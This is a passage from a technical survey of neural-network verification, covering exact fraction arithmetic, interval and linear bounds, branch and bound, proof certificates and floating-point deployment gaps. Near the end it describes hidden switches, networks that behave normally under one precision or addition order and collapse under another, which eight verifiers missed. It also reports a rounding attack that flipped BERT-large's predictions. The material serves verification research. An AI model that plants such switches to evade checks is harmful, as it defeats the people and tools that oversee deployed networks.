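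For activations that are polynomials of degree 2 or more, they prove that finding a chosen bit of a gradient is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such activations allow a network to multiply two of its own values. With squaring, for example,

x · y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

The result holds even if every value inside the network stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of digits, so rescaling the layers to keep the values small would not remove it.

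One step in the proof for piecewise-linear activations needs a small repair. Doron-Arad and Mossel assume that a sum is at most one bit longer than the longer of its two terms. That is true of whole numbers and of fractions with a common denominator, but not of fractions in general. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, and adding 1/7 gives 71/105. Putting all the parameters over one denominator first, as in the recurrence above, makes the assumption true. That denominator can be the product of all the parameters' denominators, which has no more bits than the description of the network, so the running time remains polynomial.

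Learned attention multiplies activations together. If queries, keys and values have fractions of length b, a query-key score has length about 2b, as do the sparsemax weights computed from such scores. Multiplying a weight by a value gives about 3b. Tripling the length at each of GPT-2's 12 layers would turn a 50-bit fraction into one of about 27 million bits, or more than 3 megabytes per number. This is close to a worst case, because a head that puts all its weight on one position has a weight of exactly 1 and doesn't lengthen the value. Still, this growth makes exact evaluation of a whole sparsemax transformer look impractical, even though every number in it is a fraction. A program head avoids the problem because its rule fixes the attention weights.

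### An estimate for a float32 layer

To estimate how long the fractions get in a layer of realistic size, we use a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the size of GPT-2's first MLP map. It has about 2.4 million weights. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, the smallest is likely to be around 2^−25 in absolute value. Float32 numbers just below that size are multiples of 2^−49, so we assume that every weight, bias and input is a multiple of 2^−49 with an absolute value below 1.

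Each is then a whole number of at most 49 bits divided by 2^49. The product of a weight and an input is a whole number of at most 98 bits divided by 2^98. Summing 768 products and a bias can add another 10 bits, since 769 is less than 2^10. A pre-activation therefore has a numerator of at most 108 bits, which fits in two 64-bit machine words.

The slope adds more. In lowest terms, the float32 version of 0.01 is 5,368,709/2^29, so it lengthens the denominator by 29 bits per layer. If further layers of the same kind follow, each adds 49 + 29 = 78 bits to the denominator and at most 88 to the numerator:

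| Layer | Pre-activation's denominator | Longest possible numerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^98 | 108 bits |
| 2 | 2^176 | 196 bits |
| 3 | 2^254 | 284 bits |
| 12 | 2^956 | 1,076 bits |

After twelve layers, a number fills only 17 machine words. Somani's circuit has one LeakyReLU layer, so its numbers stay close to the sizes in the first rows of the table until the last few linear maps.

The slope causes much of this growth and is easy to change before training. Using the exact fraction 1/100 multiplies the denominator by 100, which adds fewer than 7 bits instead of 29. A slope of 1/128 adds 7 bits and keeps every denominator a power of two.

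### Reducing fractions or sharing a denominator

Python's Fraction type, like most software for exact fractions, reduces every result to lowest terms. To do this, it finds the greatest common divisor of numerator and denominator and divides both by it. This keeps each number as short as possible, but it adds a division procedure to every operation. A program that skipped the reduction and used the schoolbook rule

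a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd)

would quickly run into trouble. Adding 768 products that each have denominator 2^98 would give a denominator of 2^75,264, although 2^98 is enough.

Exact arithmetic takes less computation when the weights are floating-point numbers, because all the denominators are powers of two. A program can choose one exponent for a whole layer, store every weight as an integer and keep the exponent separately. It then doesn't need to find a common denominator for additions, multiplications only multiply integers and add exponents, and the sign of a pre-activation is the sign of an integer. To shorten a result, the program can count the trailing zeros in the numerator's binary form, which is much faster than a general search for common divisors.

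Sharing one exponent across a layer pads numerators with bits they don't need. In the layer above, because of a few tiny weights, all 2.4 million use 49 binary places, although most need 30 or fewer. Float32 can store numbers as small as 2^−149, and a single weight of that size would make every numerator in the layer about 100 bits longer. Giving each neuron its own exponent confines this padding to the neuron with the small weight.

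Slopes such as 1/100 also work with a shared denominator, like the example's slope of 1/10, but the program must track a power of 25 alongside the power of two. Sparsemax is less convenient because it can divide by a different whole number at each position.

### When multiplying the matrices first saves work

Exact contraction replaces the circuit's fixed matrices with one small table, which saves about 2.5 million multiplications per position.

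The number of multiplications needed to make the table depends on the order in which the matrices are multiplied. The four matrices are 2 × 768, 768 × 64, 64 × 768 and 768 × 3,072. Starting from the two-row end takes about 4.9 million multiplications. Starting from the other end takes about 307 million, roughly 60 times as many, because the intermediate matrices have 64 or 768 rows instead of two. Both orders give identical tables in exact arithmetic, so the verifier can start from the two-row end. After about two positions, a table made this way has saved as much work as it took to make.

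The table's entries are longer than the original weights. If each of the four matrices has denominator 2^49, the table has denominator 2^196, with numerators of up to about 222 bits. Multiplying by a table entry takes several times as long as multiplying by a 49-bit weight, but the verifier does only 1/400 as many multiplications. The logits don't get longer, because their denominator contains the same four factors whether the verifier multiplies the matrices first or last.

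Contraction makes things worse in some other cases:

- **Thin matrices.** A head's output and value maps have 98,304 entries together. Their product is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824.
- **Sparse matrices.** If two 768 × 768 matrices have ten nonzero entries in each row, they have 15,360 in total. Each row of their product can have 100, which makes up to 76,800, and these are longer numbers as well.
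- **Branches that change between inputs.** With two square layers of width 768, evaluating one input takes about 1.2 million multiplications. Multiplying the two matrices together takes 453 million. This is worthwhile only if at least 768 inputs take the same branches, because the matrix between the layers depends on the signs.

### Run times for the quote circuit

Somani reports the following times for the circuit and its 1,280 prompts:

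| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Exact contraction, once | 16.04 s |
| Folding all 1,280 prompts | 50.58 s |
| Comparisons in the solver | too short to measure |
| Total | 66.61 s |
| Building the monolithic encoding of one prompt | about 494 s |

The parts add up to 66.62 because Somani rounded each separately. The total covers all four properties, including the repeated evaluations with an edge deleted.

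Folding takes about 40 milliseconds per prompt, or 52 if the contraction time is divided among all the prompts. Even for a single prompt, contraction and folding together would take about 16 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the time needed to build the monolithic encoding.

Building the monolithic encoding for all 1,280 prompts would take about 632,000 seconds, or a little over a week, at 494 seconds each. This extrapolation assumes that every prompt takes equally long and that the encodings share no work. At the same rate, encoding the eight prompts on which Somani compared the two methods would have taken more than an hour, about 60 times as long as verifying the whole domain. The encoding time may be why he compared only eight.

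Both methods are exact, so rounding does not explain the difference. If the monolithic encoding covers three positions, the MLP's two matrices contribute about 14 million weights to its constraints, and 494 seconds is about 35 microseconds per weight. Most of that time probably goes into building the symbolic expressions rather than into arithmetic with long numbers.

In Somani's small models, the size of such an encoding depends on the network's design. For the quote task, the encoding took about 113,000 logical assertions per edge with BandNorm and 66,000 without normalization. With program heads it took 31,000, but the circuit had different edges. Folding avoids all these assertions.

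The 40 milliseconds are surprisingly short. Computing the first MLP's pre-activations at one position takes 2.4 million multiplications, which would leave only 17 nanoseconds for each. Multiplying Python's arbitrary-precision integers typically takes longer than that, and multiplying its Fractions takes far longer. The verifier may reuse results, since two prompts with the same kind of quotation mark in the same place need the same pre-activations there. It may also use fast compiled code for integer arithmetic. Somani does not break the time down further or name the hardware, so the comparison between his two methods is more informative than the absolute times.

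### A case where exact arithmetic was too slow

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, used fractions for a much heavier calculation. Their certifier needs an upper bound on each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. It repeatedly replaces the matrix A with AᵀA, the table of dot products between A's columns. Each replacement squares the spectral norm. After n rounds, the certifier takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, which is never less than that matrix's spectral norm, and then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring.

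Each round multiplies matrix entries together, so the fractions double in length. After 12 rounds, 49-bit entries would grow to about 200,000 bits. Tobler and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the matrix after each round and truncating its entries to 16 decimal places. They calculate a limit on the resulting error and add it to the bound, so it remains a true upper bound. The numbers then stay roughly the same length, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

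Computing the bounds was still slow, taking 20 minutes for a network that classifies pictures of clothing (the Fashion MNIST dataset) and hours for one that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports tens of hours for the input layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone. Once the bounds were computed, checking one output took about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing.

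Murray cut the computation from tens of hours to minutes by computing AᵀA in double precision. The certifier calculates how large the rounding error in that product can be and adds it to the bound. It does everything else in fractions. This saves so much time because the number of multiplications in the product grows with the cube of the matrix's width, while the rest of the work grows only with the square.

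A second change, using AAᵀ instead of AᵀA, brought the time down to seconds. The two products have the same spectral norm, but the CIFAR-10 layer has 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, so AᵀA is 3,072 × 3,072 and AAᵀ is only 512 × 512. After the first round, each product needs 216 times fewer multiplications. All the layers of the CIFAR-10 network together took 19.5 seconds. For the three image classifiers tested, the bounds differed from the slow version's by less than 4 parts in 100 billion.

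The standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of n terms in double precision involves (1 + 2^−53)^n − 1. For a million terms, this is a fraction whose denominator has 53 million bits, too long to write out, so Murray's error calculation uses a slightly larger but much shorter fraction, n · 2^−53 / (1 − n · 2^−53).

Folding doesn't need this kind of compromise, because it has no cubic step to repeat for each prompt. It multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes 2.4 million multiplications in the first MLP map. One round on the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix takes about 29 billion multiplications, or half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry.

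### Checking a solver's proof exactly

Desmartin and colleagues timed exact arithmetic on a different task, checking proofs that the region verifier Marabou had already found. Their checker computes without rounding and runs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving them correct. On two sets of benchmark problems, the checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's solving and checking combined.

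That ratio understates how slow the exact checker is, because Marabou spends nearly all its time searching for a proof. On the vehicle-collision network, where Marabou took 5.40 seconds per query, the average ratio would put the exact checker at about 25 seconds, thousands of times as long as Marabou's own floating-point check. Arithmetic probably explains only part of this gap, since Marabou's checker is ordinary C++, while the Imandra version is a functional program that Desmartin's team also had to prove theorems about.

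## How approximate bounds compare

An approximate verifier computes a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact value. A positive bound proves the claim. If the bound is zero or negative, the true margin may still be positive, so the verifier returns "unknown".

An approximate bound can be lower than the true margin because of rounding or because the input can vary. At a single input, only rounding matters, and a fast floating-point calculation can replace most of the exact one. Over a region of inputs, neurons can change branch, so folding alone is not enough.

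### Intervals at a single input

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. The rules for an affine map are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

w · [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w is at least 0, and [wb, wa] if w is negative.

To cover rounding errors, the computer rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, build a verifier called JET that uses such rules. LeakyReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [LeakyReLU(l), LeakyReLU(u)].

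Take the pre-activation 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 1/2 again, which ordinary single precision gives the wrong sign. With outward rounding, the steps are:

- 2^24 + 1 lies in [2^24, 2^24 + 2];
- subtracting 2^24 gives [0, 2];
- subtracting 1/2 gives [−1/2, 3/2].

The result contains the true value, 1/2. It also contains zero, which warns the program that it doesn't know the sign.

Such warnings are rare in double precision. If a pre-activation is the sum of 768 products whose absolute values total about 10, its rounding error is at most about 10^−12. If pre-activations are spread evenly over a range of length 1, about two in a trillion lie that close to zero. Somani's 1,280 prompts involve about 12 million pre-activations, if each prompt has 9,216, so there would probably be no warnings in double precision and about 11,000 in single precision.

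In deep networks, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. An affine map multiplies their width by up to the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 31 for 768 weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. LeakyReLU with a small slope almost removes the width of negative pre-activations, so if half of them are negative, the factor falls to about 16. Ten such layers multiply the width by about a trillion, so a width of 10^−12 grows to about 1. Repeating the calculation with more digits fixes this, unless the true value is exactly zero. In that case the interval contains zero however many digits are used, and the program needs fractions.

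### The floating-point filter

A verifier can therefore use intervals first and fractions only when an interval leaves the answer open. This method, called a floating-point filter, comes from computational geometry. Geometric programs constantly need to know on which side of the line through p and q a third point r lies. The answer is the sign of

(q1 − p1)(r2 − p2) − (q2 − p2)(r1 − p1)

and a wrong sign can make the program build an impossible shape. The program computes the expression in floating point together with a limit on the rounding error. If the result is further from zero than this limit, its sign is certain. Otherwise, the program computes the expression again exactly.

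For a LeakyReLU network at one input, the filter has three steps:

1. Propagate outward-rounded intervals from the input to the margins.
2. If the interval of every margin excludes zero, read off the decision.
3. Otherwise, evaluate the network in fractions.

Some pre-activation intervals may contain zero without affecting the decision, because LeakyReLU is continuous. If a pre-activation lies in [−10^−12, 10^−12], its activation lies in an interval no wider than that, whichever branch is correct. A sign certificate requires the sign of every pre-activation, but if a sign in the first layer is uncertain, the verifier has to recompute only that neuron's sum in fractions.

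The filter would almost certainly have decided all 1,280 of Somani's prompts without using fractions, since rounding is very unlikely to have affected any of them. It would have produced narrow intervals around the logits and radii rather than exact values, so it is better suited to checking decisions than to publishing numbers that others can reproduce exactly.

### Why regions are harder

A neuron is undecided over a region if some inputs in the region take one branch and some take the other. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of branches, each with its own affine formula. Gokavarapu describes a ReLU network as a union of 2^N polyhedra, one for each combination of branches across its N neurons, though many may be empty.

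For ReLU networks, deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the branches a counterexample takes, a verifier can confirm that one exists by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

The problem is also as hard as any in NP, because a network can encode a logical formula. Let p, q and r be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. If each is 0 or 1, then

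1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. To represent "not r", replace r with 1 − r. The expression

p − ReLU(2p − 1)

is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1, so it can exclude the values in between. Asking whether some input makes every clause equal to 1 and every such expression equal to 0 is the same as asking whether the formula can be true.

The hardness carries over to LeakyReLU because two LeakyReLU neurons can form a ReLU:

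ReLU(z) = (LeakyReLU(z) + α · LeakyReLU(−z)) / (1 − α²)

If z is positive, the numerator is z − α²z. If z is negative, it is αz − αz = 0.

### Intervals over a region

Let each input of the example network move by up to 3/100, so that x1 lies between 0.47 and 0.53 and x2 between 0.22 and 0.28. The claim is that A beats B throughout this square. Interval arithmetic gives:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Activation |
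|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.19, 0.31] | [0.19, 0.31] |
| 2 | [−0.31, −0.19] | [−0.031, −0.019] |
| 3 | [−0.09, 0.09] | [−0.009, 0.09] |

The margin is a1 + 3·a2 + 2·a3 − 1/10. Putting in the three lower limits gives

0.19 − 0.093 − 0.018 − 0.1 = −0.021

so the verifier returns "unknown".

This bound is too low because intervals don't capture how the neurons' values depend on each other. Neuron 1 is at its lowest when x1 − x2 = 0.19 and neuron 2 when x1 − x2 = 0.31, so they can't both be at their lowest at once. Bounding A and B separately and then subtracting would give an even lower bound of −0.24.

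### Linear bounds and the LeakyReLU triangle

Linear bound propagation keeps these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines in terms of its input. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. For a pre-activation between l < 0 and u > 0, the formulas that Antal and colleagues give for LeakyReLU are

a ≥ z

a ≥ αz

a ≤ ((u − αl)·z − (1 − α)·ul) / (u − l)

Together, the linear bounds form a triangle around the bent graph, with the upper side joining the graph's two endpoints. No smaller convex shape contains the graph, but the triangle also contains points that the neuron can't produce. At z = 0, the upper side is too high by (1 − α)·u·|l|/(u − l). For ReLU, the gap is u·|l|/(u − l), so LeakyReLU's triangle is slightly thinner.

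CROWN uses one lower line instead of two, a ≥ s·z, where the verifier can choose any slope s from α to 1. It then works backwards from the margin:

1. Where an activation has a positive coefficient, replace it with its lower line. Where the coefficient is negative, use the upper line.
2. Substitute the affine map that produced z, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
3. Set each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest value if it is negative.

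In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are decided throughout the square, so a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = −(x1 − x2)/10 exactly. Only neuron 3 needs a line:

margin ≥ (7/10)(x1 − x2) + 2s(x1 − 2·x2) − 1/10

The right side is smallest at x1 = 0.47 and x2 = 0.28, where it equals 0.033 − 0.18s. With s = 1 this is −0.147, which is worse than the interval bound. With s = 1/10 it is 0.015, or 3/200, which proves the claim, as would any slope below 11/60. Because the bound depends on the slope, verifiers such as α-CROWN search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

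### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast an output can change. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin and no input moves by more than t, the margin falls by at most L·t. The verifier needs only L and the margin at the centre, and it can reuse L for every input.

A simple way to find L is to multiply together one number from each layer. For this kind of disturbance, that number is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's matrix. LeakyReLU has slope at most 1, so it doesn't increase the product. The example's first layer has row sums 2, 2 and 3, and the margin's weights (1, 3, 2) add up to 6, so L = 3 · 6 = 18. The bound is 3/40 − 18 · 3/100 = −0.465. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues measures disturbances by Euclidean length, for which the corresponding number is the spectral norm.

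The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 7.4, the margin's rate of change where neuron 3 is positive. Even this constant gives a bound of only −0.147, because it has to cover the steepest part of the function. The margin falls most elsewhere, at the corner where neuron 3 is negative and the rate of change is 2.

The methods compare as follows, where the last column gives the movement t below which each proves the claim:

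| Method | Bound for t = 3/100 | Proves the claim for t below |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, L = 18 | −0.465 | 1/240 |
| Lipschitz, L = 7.4 | −0.147 | 3/296 |
| Linear, s = 1 | −0.147 | 3/296 |
| Intervals | −0.021 | 3/128 |
| Linear, s = 1/10 | 0.015 | 3/80 |
| Exact minimum | 0.015 | 3/80 |

Linear bounds don't always reach the exact minimum, even with the best slopes. They do here because the worst input is at a corner of the square where neuron 3's pre-activation is at its lowest, and the line with s = 1/10 touches the graph there.

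### Examining both branches

Splitting on neuron 3 gives the exact minimum without a good choice of slope.

If z3 ≤ 0, then a3 = z3/10 and the margin is (9/10)·x1 − (11/10)·x2 − 1/10. Its minimum is 3/200, at the corner (0.47, 0.28).

In the **keep** case, z3 ≥ 0, so a3 = z3 and the margin is (27/10)·x1 − (47/10)·x2 − 1/10. Its minimum over the allowed part of the square is 129/2000, at (0.47, 0.235).

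The smaller of the two is 3/200, so A wins everywhere in the square.

In the "keep" case, the verifier must also use the condition z3 ≥ 0. Without it, the minimum would again be −0.147, at a corner where z3 is negative. The verifier β-CROWN includes such conditions by subtracting a multiple of them. Here x1 − 2·x2 is at least 0, so subtracting β(x1 − 2·x2) from the margin gives a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = 47/20, x2 cancels and the bound becomes (7/20)·x1 − 1/10, whose minimum is exactly 129/2000.

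### Measured differences

Antal and colleagues measured both approaches in their 2025 paper. The exact method splits the region at every undecided neuron, while the relaxed one uses the triangle relaxation. The paper gives formulas for LeakyReLU, but all the networks it tests use ReLU neurons, some with a hard sigmoid or unit step at the output. Like ReLU, LeakyReLU splits into two cases, so the pattern probably carries over, though the measured times won't.

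Their largest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons. The average times for four safety properties were:

| Property | Exact, 8 threads | Relaxed, 1 thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,245 s | 2,293 s |
| 2 | 44,716 s | 2,316 s |
| 3 | 279 s | 12 s |
| 4 | 98 s | 11 s |

The relaxed method was faster but proved fewer networks safe. For property 4, the exact method proved 12 of 13 networks safe, while the relaxed method proved only 7 of those 12. The exact method produced between 542 and 13,143 pieces per network, far fewer than the 2^300 possible combinations of branches.

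The difference was larger for networks that keep a drone hovering. Of 16 problems, the exact method proved 9, found 3 unsafe and reached the 48-hour limit on 4. The relaxed method finished every problem in under 90 seconds and proved none.

The exact and relaxed methods get closer in both results and running time as the region shrinks. Antal's team tested them on four inputs to a network that classifies sonar signals, using disturbances of different sizes. At a size of 0.01, the exact method took 206 seconds on one input and the relaxed method took 0.4 seconds, but the relaxed method missed one of the two provable cases. At 0.001 and below, both methods proved all four. At 0.00001, both took about a tenth of a second on the input that had taken the exact method 206 seconds, because very few neurons are undecided in such a small region.

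If an input has no upper limit, relaxation can be slower and weaker. On one ACAS Xu network, removing the limit on the aircraft's speed raised the exact method's time from 49 to 102 seconds and the relaxed method's from 23 to 473. The relaxed method could not prove the property without this limit for any network, because every triangle becomes infinitely large.

### Branch and bound in 2025 and 2026

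Leading verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. Li and colleagues describe the loop:

1. Compute a linear lower bound on the margin over the current part of the region.
2. If its minimum is positive, this part is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the real network at the input where the bound is lowest. If the claim fails there, that input is a counterexample.
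4. If the claim holds there, split an undecided neuron into its two branches and repeat for each.

In the example with s = 1, the bound has its minimum, −0.147, at (0.47, 0.28). The actual margin there is positive (3/200), so the input is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits neuron 3.

The choice of neuron to split can greatly affect the running time. Li's team multiplies the triangle's error at the false alarm by the neuron's influence on the bound, and splits the neuron with the largest product. In their example, two ReLU neurons have equal influence, one with pre-activations from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. If their pre-activations at the false alarm are 8 and 0, the triangle is too high by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so splitting the second helps more even though its range is narrower.

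They compared this rule with an older one, BaBSR, on image classifiers:

| Network | BaBSR: mean branches (median) | New rule: mean branches (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) |

The new rule had a much lower mean on one network and a higher mean on two. The gaps between means and medians are large because linear bounds settle most cases with little or no splitting, while a few cases need enormous searches, as one would expect for an NP-complete problem.

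A verifier can also learn from branches it has finished. Suppose it has proved the claim for all inputs on which neurons 1 and 3 are both negative. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, encode this as

b1 + b3 ≥ 1

where each b is 1 if its neuron is positive and 0 if it is negative. The inequality can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search, including parts where neither neuron has been split yet.

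Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, which finished first in the 2025 verification competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16. The scoring discourages careless answers, but it is a much weaker standard than a proof.

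Rounding can still produce wrong answers. Tsao and Talbot tested five verifiers on nine small benchmark problems, after switching off the counterexample searches that some of them run first. On CPUs, α,β-CROWN reported two false claims as proved. PyRAT did the same on a GPU, where it doesn't control the direction of rounding. With outward rounding on a CPU, PyRAT made no errors but solved only one problem within five minutes. JET also made no errors and solved two. The test was small and didn't use the tools' competition settings, under which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT answered the whole benchmark correctly.

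### Searching in floating point and checking in fractions

Gokavarapu proposes exporting proofs that a separate program checks using fractions, which guards against such errors. The proofs use two kinds of certificate, both lists of non-negative fractions. The checker multiplies known inequalities by these fractions and adds up the results.

An entailment certificate proves a new inequality. For the example's square, the known inequalities and their multipliers are:

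| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 47/100 | 9/10 |
| −x2 ≥ −28/100 | 11/10 |
| a3 − x1/10 + x2/5 ≥ 0 | 2 |

The third is the lower line with s = 1/10. The weighted sum is

(7/10)·x1 − (7/10)·x2 + 2·a3 ≥ 115/1000

The left side is the margin plus 1/10, so the margin is at least 3/200. A complete proof also has to show that neurons 1 and 2 stay on their branches. Adding the first two inequalities gives x1 − x2 ≥ 19/100, which is enough to show this.

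A Farkas certificate proves that a set of inequalities has no solution. The negation of the claim is that the margin is at most 0. Adding this inequality, with multiplier 1, to the three above cancels all the variables and leaves 0 ≥ 3/200, which is false, so no counterexample can exist.

Gokavarapu proves that if a set of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has no solution, a Farkas certificate with rational multipliers can prove it. With d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. The example has three variables (x1, x2 and a3) and uses four nonzero multipliers. A branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for each finished branch, so the whole proof can still be very long.

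Multipliers from a floating-point solver usually need correction. If the solver stores 9/10 as a double, x1 no longer cancels exactly and the checker rejects the certificate. The exporter then has to replace the multipliers with suitable nearby fractions or recompute the bound.

For eligible networks, alabsystems' open-source verifier *ny* recomputes the CROWN bound in fractions and writes entailment and Farkas certificates, which a separate program can check. The slopes can safely come from the floating-point search, because every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound. A badly rounded slope may make the bound too weak to prove the claim, but it can't make a false claim pass.

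Certificates are available only for fully connected ReLU networks without side connections and with at most 8,192 hidden neurons. LeakyReLU is not on that list, but one could rewrite each LeakyReLU neuron as two ReLU neurons:

LeakyReLU(z) = ReLU(z) − α · ReLU(−z)

This would bring LeakyReLU networks with up to 4,096 hidden neurons within the limit. By default, alabsystems turns certificates on when the proof layer is enabled, but competition mode turns them off to solve more problems in the available time.

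A verifier can also limit how much of the search needs exact treatment. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes using triangles for all undecided neurons first. If the result is "unknown", the verifier enforces the true two-branch rule for only some of those neurons. If that also fails, it splits the region. This resembles the floating-point filter, but the slow step here is a search over branches, which can take exponential time, while the filter's slow step at a single input is one evaluation in fractions.

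## What an exact result says about the network that runs in floating point

An exact proof applies to the exported network, but the deployed network rounds, so its logits usually differ slightly from the exact ones. The deployed network is guaranteed to make the same decision only if the exact margin is larger than the largest change that rounding could make to it.

Suppose the example network runs in float32 and adds from left to right. Its exact margin is 3/40, or 0.075. Float32 can't store 1/10 exactly, so the running network uses 13,421,773/2^27 for both the slope and the bias, which lowers the margin by about 2.6 × 10^−9. Rounding during the calculation lowers it by another 9.3 × 10^−9. Exporting the stored constants instead of 1/10 would remove only the first difference, but the second is far too small to change the decision.

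### Somani's measured link to PyTorch

Somani compared the exact candidate logits of the quote circuit with the ones PyTorch computed. The largest difference was 1.11 × 10^−8. If both logits were off by that much in opposite directions, the margin between them would change by 2.22 × 10^−8. Based on the circuit's robustness radii, every margin is almost certainly much larger than that.

Somani reports this difference as measured, not proved, and doesn't claim that it holds on all hardware. The maximum could be larger on a processor that adds the products in a different order. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO* that even repeated runs on one graphics processor can give slightly different outputs, because the timing of parallel threads can affect the order of additions.

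Yao's team also ran several networks on four types of graphics processor and compared the differences between devices with the largest errors that floating-point rules permit for each operation. For transformers, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those limits.

The difference between typical and worst-case floating-point errors can change a network's prediction. In one test, an attacker could choose the error in each operation, up to the worst-case limit. The attacker switched the prediction of BERT-large, a language model, to a chosen alternative in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how far behind the alternative started. When the limits were based on measured differences instead, the attacker never succeeded. A proof for all hardware has to allow for the worst case, even though errors on real hardware aren't chosen to cause harm.

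### LeakyReLU's negative branch rounds

ReLU never rounds, because it returns either its input or 0. LeakyReLU also returns positive inputs unchanged, but it multiplies negative inputs by a slope, and float32 usually has to round the result. The product of two 24-bit significands can have 48 bits, and float32 keeps only 24.

For example, the float32 value of 0.01 is 5,368,709/2^29. If z is −5, the exact product is −26,843,545/2^29. The numerator is odd and has 25 binary digits, so float32 rounds the result to −26,843,544/2^29.

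A slope that is a power of two avoids this. Multiplying by 1/128 lowers the exponent by 7 and leaves the significand unchanged, so the result is exact unless it underflows, meaning it is too close to zero for the format to keep all its digits. The smallest positive float32 number is 2^−149, so multiplying −2^−149 by 1/128 gives zero. Some software rounds more coarsely near zero. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces float32 results smaller in magnitude than 2^−126 with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off.

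Rounding can also give a pre-activation z the wrong sign, so the floating-point network takes the wrong LeakyReLU branch. This adds no error beyond the error in z and the rounding error from multiplying z by the slope, because LeakyReLU is continuous and its slope never exceeds 1.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding can make complete verifiers wrong about the network that runs in floating point. They searched for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary was almost exactly the distance being verified. The verifier reported these inputs as robust, but the running network classified other inputs within that distance differently.

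Szász and colleagues proved more generally that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for its deployments. Their proof needs only a sum of fixed numbers. One of their examples adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. In single precision, adding from left to right gives the correct answer, 512. If 2^24 is added first and −2^24 last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0.

Interval arithmetic doesn't solve this problem by itself. If it follows the left-to-right order, every intermediate sum is exact, so it returns the interval [512, 512], which doesn't contain 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval covers the deployed result if the verifier uses the same order and number format as the deployment. If the order differs, the interval may not cover that result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

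A sum whose result depends on floating-point precision can act as a hidden switch in a neural network. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network that recognizes handwritten digits and contains such switches had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. An exact verifier would also compute 1, so it would analyze only the network's normal behaviour.

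Another switch responds to the order of additions, which depends on the software, the processor and the batch size (the number of images processed together). The accuracy of that network was:

| Software and processor | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed both the precision switch and the switch made from 512 ones. The second switch never activated in the environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because it is hard to know every order a deployment might use.

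### False certificates from a certifier that computes exactly

Tobler and colleagues' exact certifier approves an image if the margin is larger than L · ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant and ε is the size of the permitted disturbance. This test leaves some slack because L is usually larger than the fastest rate at which the margin can fall. Murray investigated whether the slack is enough to cover the rounding error in the network that runs in floating point.

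It isn't always enough. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs in which the certifier declared the first robust at a distance that included the second, although the float32 network classified the two differently. The distances were tiny, from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. They varied with the precision of the format:

| Format | Distances at which certificates failed |
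|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

Murray then searched for failures that could matter in practice, using unmodified test images and the standard disturbance sizes of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray found no such failures in the naturally trained networks.

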